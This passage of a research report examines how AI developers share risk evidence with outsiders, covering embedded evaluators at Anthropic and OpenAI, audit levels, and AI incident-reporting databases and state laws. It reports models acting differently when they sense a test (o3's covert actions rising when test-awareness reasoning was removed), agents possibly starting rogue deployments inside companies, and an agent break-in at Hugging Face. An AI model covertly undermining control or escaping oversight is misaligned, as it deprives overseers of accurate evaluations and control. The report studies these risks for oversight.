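In most of these disputes, the developer had evidence that outsiders lacked and decided how much of it to release. Withholding evidence can widen a disagreement, because outsiders also draw conclusions from what a company doesn't publish.

### What outsiders infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who knows a product's quality may reveal it even if no law requires this. The argument also fits a developer that knows how risky its model is. Suppose risk runs from level 1 (safest) to level 10, and outsiders think all ten levels equally likely. The developer wants outsiders to think the risk is low. It can publish proof of the true level or stay silent, but it can't lie.

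If outsiders learned nothing from a developer's silence, they would assume it was at the average level, 5.5. Any developer at levels 1 to 5 would then do better by publishing. Outsiders who realise this will infer that a silent developer is between 6 and 10 and assume the average, 8, so developers at 6 and 7 will publish too. The remaining levels, 8 to 10, average 9, so a developer at 8 will publish. Levels 9 and 10 average 9.5, so a developer at 9 will also publish. Only a developer at level 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can work out its level from its silence.

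If AI developers were in this position, outsiders would come to know as much as the developers do, even without regulation. But this argument depends on outsiders knowing that the developer has the evidence, and on publication having no drawbacks for the developer.

Suppose instead that only half of developers have tested for the risk, and that the other half can't prove they haven't. Of 100 developers, 50 have no results, and outsiders put their average risk at 5.5. Among the 50 with results, the 30 at levels 1 to 6 publish, and the 20 at levels 7 to 10 stay silent. Outsiders can't tell those 20 from the 50 that never tested, so they judge all 70 by the group's average of about 6.4. A developer at level 10 therefore looks safer than it is, and the untested developers look somewhat riskier than they should.

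Concern that publishing would help rivals or attackers has a similar effect. A developer with this concern might publish only if doing so lowers outsiders' estimate by more than two levels. Developers at levels 1 to 5 would then publish, those at 6 to 10 would stay silent, and outsiders would put all the silent ones at 8.

In rare cases, a developer at level 2 might have proof that is too dangerous to publish at all, perhaps because it explains exactly how the safeguards detect an attack. Its staff would believe the risk is 2, while outsiders would believe it is 8 because they can't distinguish the developer from companies with something to hide. Both groups would have reasoned correctly from what they know, yet the staff may decide that outsiders are alarmists, and outsiders may decide that the staff are complacent.

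An evaluator could close this gap by examining the secret proof and publishing only a verdict, if outsiders trust the evaluator and if the developer can't suppress a verdict it dislikes.

### Four companies open their internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the main trial of this approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, got its approval to publish any confidential facts, and then published one report on all four.

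METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents might plausibly have tried to start a small rogue deployment and succeeded, but could not have made one that was very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop over the following months.

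The judgement about safeguards probably depended most on private evidence. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities and read about its misbehaviour in system cards, but they can't see how closely a company watches its own agents. METR also used public sources, and its summary doesn't include a judgement based on public evidence alone, so the trial doesn't show how far the private evidence moved METR's judgement, or in which direction.

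The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier contracts. But a company could leave without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its confidential information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left, readers would not know that it had taken part or that the evidence existed.

METR discloses other limits. It let companies redact or anonymise non-public information, and mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims were therefore removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced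 these choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

The joint verdict avoids comparing the four companies, so if one monitored its agents much less carefully than the others, a reader would probably think too well of that company and too badly of the other three.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's trial covered one month. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded assessors ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge.

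Anthropic began giving independent evaluators deeper access with six people from METR. One aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The six have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

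OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations. The table compares their arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Team and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
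| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Redactions as above; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

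OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

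Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board may see the risk differently from the public.

Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could keep some of the most useful evidence out of the public reports, because staff often voice doubts that they never write down, as the engineers at NASA did.

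However, Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. Such rights partly restore the disclosure argument, because readers at least learn that evidence exists and that the company withheld it, though they still can't tell whether it did so to protect a trade secret or to hide a bad result.

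### The case for going deeper

The strongest technical reason for deeper access is evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, quantifies the effect Hobbhahn reported. Removing o3's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both tests required editing the chain of thought, which black-box access doesn't allow.

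Even evaluators who can read a model's chain of thought can miss signs that it is aware of being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote about being tested 0.8% of the time, but Anthropic found unspoken signs of awareness 6.5% of the time when it examined the model's internal computations. Two careful evaluators with different levels of access could therefore disagree about how far to trust the same test.

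Apollo proposes access parity, under which external evaluators would get the same kinds of access the developer used for its own tests, or an equivalent, unless the developer could show that this was unnecessary. This would remove one cause of disagreement between external evaluators and internal testers. Evaluators would still not have the product team's logs, so they could be wrong about how often attacks happen in ordinary use.

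Apollo also argues that evaluators need to be present earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Some risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and habits as on the model, and outside evaluators who only have access to the model can't examine that monitoring or those habits.

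Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a more general case. They compare AI with company accounts and food supply chains, where independent auditors already examine confidential records and publish conclusions that others rely on. Because audits differ in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
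- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to affect their conclusions.

The AALs describe how sure a reader can be of the result, unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe what an evaluator receives. At AAL-4, outsiders would know that the company had withheld nothing important from the auditor, as the ten-level example assumed. At AAL-1, they have to trust the company about that, so a sceptic and an optimist can read the same favourable audit and both keep their opinions.

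Brundage and colleagues also want audits to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the outcome, as do developers who argue against access.

These arguments are about accuracy. Evaluators with deeper access should make fewer mistakes, but they might disagree with the company more than before.

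### Security and secrets on both sides

Each additional person with access to an unreleased model is someone else an attacker could bribe, trick or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, describes seven kinds of security risk from evaluators' access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work has ended. It rates these risks for six types of access, from sending queries to entering the computing infrastructure. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are informed opinion, not a record of how often evaluators have caused breaches.

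The paper proposes matching the protection to the access, for example by giving evaluators only what a task requires, and only for a limited time. Working on site, as the embedded assessors do, should reduce the danger further because sensitive files can stay on the developer's machines. METR (2026) describes its own six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restrict information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model only by a code name. Companies already share secrets with other outsiders, such as financial auditors and the security firms they pay to attack their systems.

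However, such precautions can prevent researchers from connecting related evidence. If only the researchers working on one model may discuss it, a colleague who saw the same odd behaviour in another model may never hear that it also occurred in the first.

Evaluators also have information they want to keep private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define a mutual privacy problem as one where the evaluator needs some of the information the model owner wants to protect, and the owner needs some of the information the evaluator wants to protect.

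The most important thing for an evaluator to keep secret is usually the test itself. If a developer sees the questions, it may train on them, deliberately or not, and the next model's score will be a poor measure of its abilities. This is why the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld the fully private set. Developers also have an incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another, so evaluators need a way to confirm which version they have.

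Embedding evaluators helps with the second problem but may worsen the first. Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, which makes it harder to hide a test from OpenAI. Bucknall and colleagues discuss cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both sides, but find that existing arrangements are rarely designed with the evaluator's privacy in mind. Until such methods are ready, evaluators could keep some tests outside the company and run them on the released model.

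### Whether embedded assessors can stay independent

Developers can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. He adds that many of METR's people would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

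METR's reply is partly that it is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access and computing credit. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid. Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protection, including standard contracts to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditor and developer. OpenAI's programme has rules on conflicts and waiting periods. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation or for deciding what embedded evaluators should see. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An assessor with that much at stake in a partnership may find it hard to publish a damning report.

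Donations and disclosure do not resolve Gyges's point about revocation, because only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage and automated research, METR has so far agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows how either organisation would behave if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

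Assessors may also come to share the assumptions of the staff they sit with. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but that comparison also illustrates this risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

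If METR's estimates moved towards those of Anthropic's staff after it gained deeper access, outsiders could not tell whether evidence or daily contact with the staff had caused the change. The certainty trough gives a reason to expect deeper access to have the opposite effect, since people who see how a figure is produced should trust it less than those who only receive the result.

Short assignments limit how much of the company's outlook assessors absorb, but they also limit how much assessors learn. METR found at OpenAI that each return visit deepened its understanding. A better safeguard might be to have a second team review the same evidence without working at the company. If only the embedded team became less worried, the evidence would be very unlikely to explain the change.

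### Has access changed an evaluator's estimate?

METR's reviews of particular models and reports contain the most direct evidence, and they point in both directions.

Private information twice made METR more comfortable. In one case, when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about facts METR couldn't verify from the model alone. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

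Later that year Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed about Opus 4, based on the evidence presented. To reach the same conclusion about Opus 4.1, METR relied on information redacted from the public version, including how the two models differed. Someone who saw only the public version would have had less reason to accept the conclusion for Opus 4.1.

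Anthropic also revised its text during that review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of them. METR (2026) also reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the agreement between METR and Anthropic therefore came from Anthropic improving its arguments, which readers of only the final reports would not see.

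METR's review of a February 2026 report went differently. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff (METR, 2026). METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was so small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

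In November 2026, deeper access left METR more concerned than Anthropic's public statements alone would have. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

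In this case, access seems to have moved METR closer to what Anthropic's staff privately thought and away from what the company had said publicly. An outsider who believed the August statement would have disagreed with both METR and Anthropic's staff.

Even people with the same access could not agree on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. They concluded that the models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff involved, which implies that it was not unanimous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration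 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Acemoglu and his colleagues' result would lead us to expect this, because people who share data can still interpret it differently.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers had to decide how much to trust METR. Some evidently trusted it, since Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect faster progress. He gives no count, and the people who follow METR's work closely are probably the most inclined to believe it.

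Access has changed evaluators' judgements, but the recorded changes are modest and don't consistently point in one direction. METR did not publish a probability of catastrophe from before and after it saw the private evidence, so nobody can say how large any change was. The reassuring cases may also be unrepresentative, because companies that expect good news have the most reason to invite an evaluator in. The assessors now starting at OpenAI could provide better evidence with little effort if each of them wrote down a probability for one specified harm before beginning work there and again after finishing.

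## Can shared incident data bring risk beliefs together?

Embedded assessors let a few outsiders see what a developer's staff see, but shared incident data could reach many more people. A red-teamer, a product analyst and an outside evaluator could all read the same records of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Whether this would bring their beliefs about risk closer together depends on what the records contain and which failures they omit.

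### Who shares what, and with whom

The public databases rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from anyone and covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. On October 13, 2025, it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions and includes events that could have caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event. The OECD separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

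Governments have begun to require reports that never reach these databases. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, grew out of a study the governor had requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended reporting of harm after release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious failure. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

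| State | In force from | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

The New York details come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and WSGR Data Advisor, all written by law firms. In California and Illinois, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

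Few people are allowed to read the Californian reports. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts the reports from public-records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. Nobody outside government can use the data yet, and even after the summaries begin, product staff at one company will not be able to read another company's reports. New York's law is somewhat more open, since it "expands access to critical safety incident reports", according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI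 Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody physically. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception, which is debatable. The 34 serious flags from Astra's simulated office work would almost certainly fall outside the law. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a state proposal to expand incident reporting.

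The European Union's AI Act covers less extreme harm, such as serious damage to one person's health. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists its deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk systems: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The Act sets a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice spells out what that duty involves. A draft of the code, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), commits companies to describing the chain of events and the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm. These reports also go to authorities.

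Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That may help one company's red-teamers learn from another's, but outsiders can't see what the companies share. In the Paris Call of November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the declaration sets no deadlines and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it.

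Most sharing therefore involves either public, news-based records with little technical detail or more detailed records that only a few officials or competitors can read.

### Forty reports against ten

Suppose two chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice. In one month, product A has 40 reported failures in 2 billion conversations, and product B has 10 in 20 million. B has the higher rate, with 0.5 reports per million conversations compared with 0.02 for A, but a reader who sees only the number of reports will think A is four times as dangerous.

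Not every failure leads to a report, so the true rate is

reports ÷ (conversations × share of failures reported)

If A's users report 80% of failures and B's report 10%, the results are as follows.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Conversations | 2 billion | 20 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Share of failures reported | 80% | 10% |
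| Actual failures | 50 | 100 |
| Failures per million conversations | 0.025 | 5 |

B is 200 times as dangerous per conversation as A, although it has a quarter of the reports. Chance can't explain the difference, because even the lowest plausible reporting rate for B is far above A's. With only 10 reports, B's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.92 per million conversations.

The share of failures that users report is uncertain. Suppose a product analyst at B believes that users report 80% of failures, as A's users do, and an outside critic believes they report 10%. From the same ten reports and the same number of conversations, the analyst calculates 0.6 failures per million conversations and the critic calculates 5. A second month of reports would leave them just as far apart. In theory, shared data may never remove this kind of disagreement, because the two people interpret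 the data differently.

Trends in incident reports can also mislead. If a newspaper runs a story about B and the share of failures reported rises from 10% to 40%, the monthly count will rise from 10 to 40 even if the chatbot hasn't changed. B's monitoring team would know from the logs that failures had not increased, while outsiders would see reports quadruple.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows methods from epidemiology to deal with these problems. Its demonstration model divides incident counts by a proxy for how much people use a type of system. It uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. It also corrects for reports that arrive days or months after the event, which would otherwise make the most recent months look safer than they were. These adjustments are sensible, but a usage proxy that covers all mental-health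 chatbots together can't show that one of them fails far more often than the rest.

Even the numerator depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many people or deployments is one incident or many. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could count as one incident, because a single faulty update caused it, or as thousands, because each user who received harmful flattery was a separate case. AIID averages more than four reports per incident, so anyone who mistakes reports for incidents will overestimate the number of incidents by a factor of more than four.

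Raw counts are still useful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Someone who believes that a kind of failure never happens would have to give up that belief after reading ten well-documented cases, but those cases shouldn't much change the view of someone who already thought it happened a few times per million conversations.

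### What a useful record contains

An incident report with few details can make disagreement worse. Suppose a report records only that a chatbot told someone to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A red-teamer who gets such answers only after hours of effort may assume that an ordinary person asked an ordinary question, and be alarmed. A product analyst may assume that someone tricked the chatbot. An external evaluator may wonder whether the safeguards were on. Each would fill in the missing details from their own experience, so the same report could confirm three different beliefs.

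They first need to know whether anyone provoked the answer and, if so, how many attempts it took. The record should also give the number of comparable uses, meaning other attacks of the same kind if the answer came from an attack, or other ordinary medical questions if it came from an ordinary question. Counting all conversations would include millions about recipes and spreadsheets.

Readers also need to know how a failure was found, because this helps them estimate how many others went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. If records show which failures both people and monitors found, the overlap can be used to estimate the total. If users report 10 of product B's failures and an automated monitor independently finds 50, including five that users reported, then users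 reported 10% of the failures the monitor found. If they report other failures at the same rate, their 10 reports imply about 100 failures in all, which is the true number in the example. The estimate is too low if blatant failures are easier for both users and monitors to notice, and an overlap of five is too small for a precise estimate. But the method gives the analyst and the critic an estimate of the reporting share that they can check, instead of a guess.

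The model version and safeguards matter because a failure may no longer be possible, or may never have been possible in the public product. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview lasted longer partly because people were unknowingly comparing different versions. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. A reader who didn't know that would overestimate the danger from the public product, but a reader who dismissed the incident because those safeguards were off might underestimate the danger inside the company.

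Near misses belong in the record because accidents are too rare to learn from quickly. If one AI agent averages one serious accident per 10 million tasks and another averages two, there is about a 39% chance that, after 10 million tasks each, the safer agent will have had at least as many accidents as the other. If near misses are 100 times as common as accidents, the safer agent will have around 100 and the other around 200, so the difference will be obvious. This works only if near misses turn into accidents equally often for both agents. A company that requires human approval for risky actions, for example, may have many near misses and hardly any accidents.

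Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD and the EU define an incident by harm that has happened, while AIID includes near harm. The only near misses California includes are cases of the kind of deception described above. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect theirs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples: the Basel II rules for banks treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

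Current reporting forms leave out most of these details. Californian reports must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has the same four items. Neither state's form requires a denominator, the method of discovery, the number of attempts or the safeguards in place, although a conscientious developer could put all of these in the description. The European Commission's template does include the product's identity and software version. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed recording how often the harm occurs.

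The short forms may be deliberate. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether an incident report should explain a failure or merely alert someone who can investigate it. Four items are enough for an alert, which has to arrive fast, but not enough to help people with different jobs agree on a risk. A developer could provide the rest in a later report, but Californian law permits such an amendment without requiring it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

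### An experiment with incident records

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) studied how reading about past incidents affects people's assessments of a new product. Their tool draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products. It compares a product with each incident on features such as the type of technology and the intended users, and shows the five most relevant cases. For a digital wallet, for example, it picked out an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations. The products are quite different, but a wallet that stores receipts could also expose them to other users.

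The 21 participants were graduate students and researchers who had used AI in the past year. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored the incidents, along with AI-written scenarios, suggested safeguards and initial ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency. Afterwards they could revise their diagrams. They rated their before and after plans on 11 qualities, including completeness, rigour and confidence.

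The revised plans got higher ratings on all 11. Participants said they had considered more kinds of risk and relied more on evidence. One person's diagram began with technical risks and grew to include ethics, bias and governance. Another said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling", but that the incident descriptions and sources gave them a way to justify it. Participants were less sure that they had become better at deciding which risks mattered most.

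Tang and colleagues caution that there was no control group, so the incidents may not have caused the improvement. People who spend up to two hours thinking about a product's risks would probably improve their plan even without the tool. The participants also knew that the researchers had built the tool and were hoping to see a change. No independent judge rated the plans, so nobody knows whether the participants' greater confidence was justified.

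The study provides reasonable evidence that incident records give people more risks to consider and more reasons to cite, but no evidence that they make people's estimates more accurate. One participant first listed bias, misinformation and job displacement by intuition, then felt a need to adjust the scores because "these are real cases". But a database of incidents contains only failures, so reading five of them shows that such failures happen, not how often. The availability heuristic would lead people to overestimate their frequency.

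The study also could not test whether shared data brings beliefs together, because participants assessed different products, with no common risk to agree about, and didn't state probabilities. Nor had their daily work given them opposing impressions of a model. Professionals may be harder to influence, like the sceptics and concerned researchers whose beliefs barely changed after weeks of studying the same material.

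At participants' request, Tang and colleagues added 13 features to the tool's comparisons, including existing safeguards, how the failure happened and which vulnerable groups it affected. The additions did not include how the failure was discovered or a denominator for working out how common it is. People who read incident records apparently notice when a case doesn't resemble their product, but may not notice that they don't know how common it is. If so, the database's designers have to include the denominator without waiting for users to ask.

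In a better test, red-teamers, product staff and external evaluators would all get the same released model and estimate the probability of one specific failure. Half would then read current incident reports, and half the same reports with denominators, methods of discovery and safeguards added. If the second group's estimates ended up closer together than the first group's, the added details would probably be the reason.

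### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flying into Washington struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. In its Aviation Safety Reporting System, analysts read each report, contact the reporter if necessary, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a database that anyone can search.

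The FAA also offers limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports the event to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may still put the violation on record. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot doesn't qualify if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) says databases like NASA's and the FAA's have been pivotal in improving safety standards. But NASA warns that its reports can't show how often something happens. Pilots choose whether to report a mistake, and the immunity they get for reporting matters most when they think someone noticed it. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude on a controller's radar is therefore more likely to report it than one who misread a checklist unnoticed. If the FAA became stricter, pilots would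 probably file more reports even if they were flying just as well. The number of reports is only a minimum for the number of incidents, and aviation gets its rates from other sources, including compulsory accident investigations and records of every departure.

An AI version could, like NASA's, separate the body that collects reports from the one that punishes. Illinois has done the opposite by sending incident reports to its Attorney General, whose office can take companies to court. That may be right for deaths and disasters, when the public wants someone held responsible, but it is a poor way to learn about near misses.

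Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while thousands of American pilots could have made any given mistake. A report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a hacking test would identify the developer to anyone in the field, even with every name removed. Immunity would also have to protect employees who report near misses from their employer, and give the employer some protection from the regulator. Otherwise the employer will discourage staff from recording incidents.

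### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Lawyers are likely to advise a company against describing its failures in writing, since a plaintiff could use the description in court. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this only partly solves the problem, because officials can still pass a report to other agencies. Staying silent about a serious incident is also a legal risk, because SB 53 has civil penalties for companies that break its rules. The best compromise is probably to make reports of serious harm compulsory and to protect voluntary reports of near misses, as aviation does. Researchers at CSET would make near-miss reports compulsory too. That would produce a more complete record, but a company can easily avoid noticing near misses if it would have to report them.

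More reports also take more work to read. *Trust but Verify* lists triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, among the choices California has to make early. A regulator with a thousand trivial reports might overlook an important one, as OpenAI's staff overlooked the significance of the first message board.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle to sharing conversations than to sharing figures. An outside evaluator would want to read a conversation in which a chatbot mishandled someone's suicidal thoughts, but the user would want to keep it private. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. A company could instead publish how many such conversations it found, how it found them and how many it examined. Readers would then lose the context and have to trust the company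 to decide which conversations counted as failures. An embedded assessor could check a sample of those decisions without publishing anyone's words.

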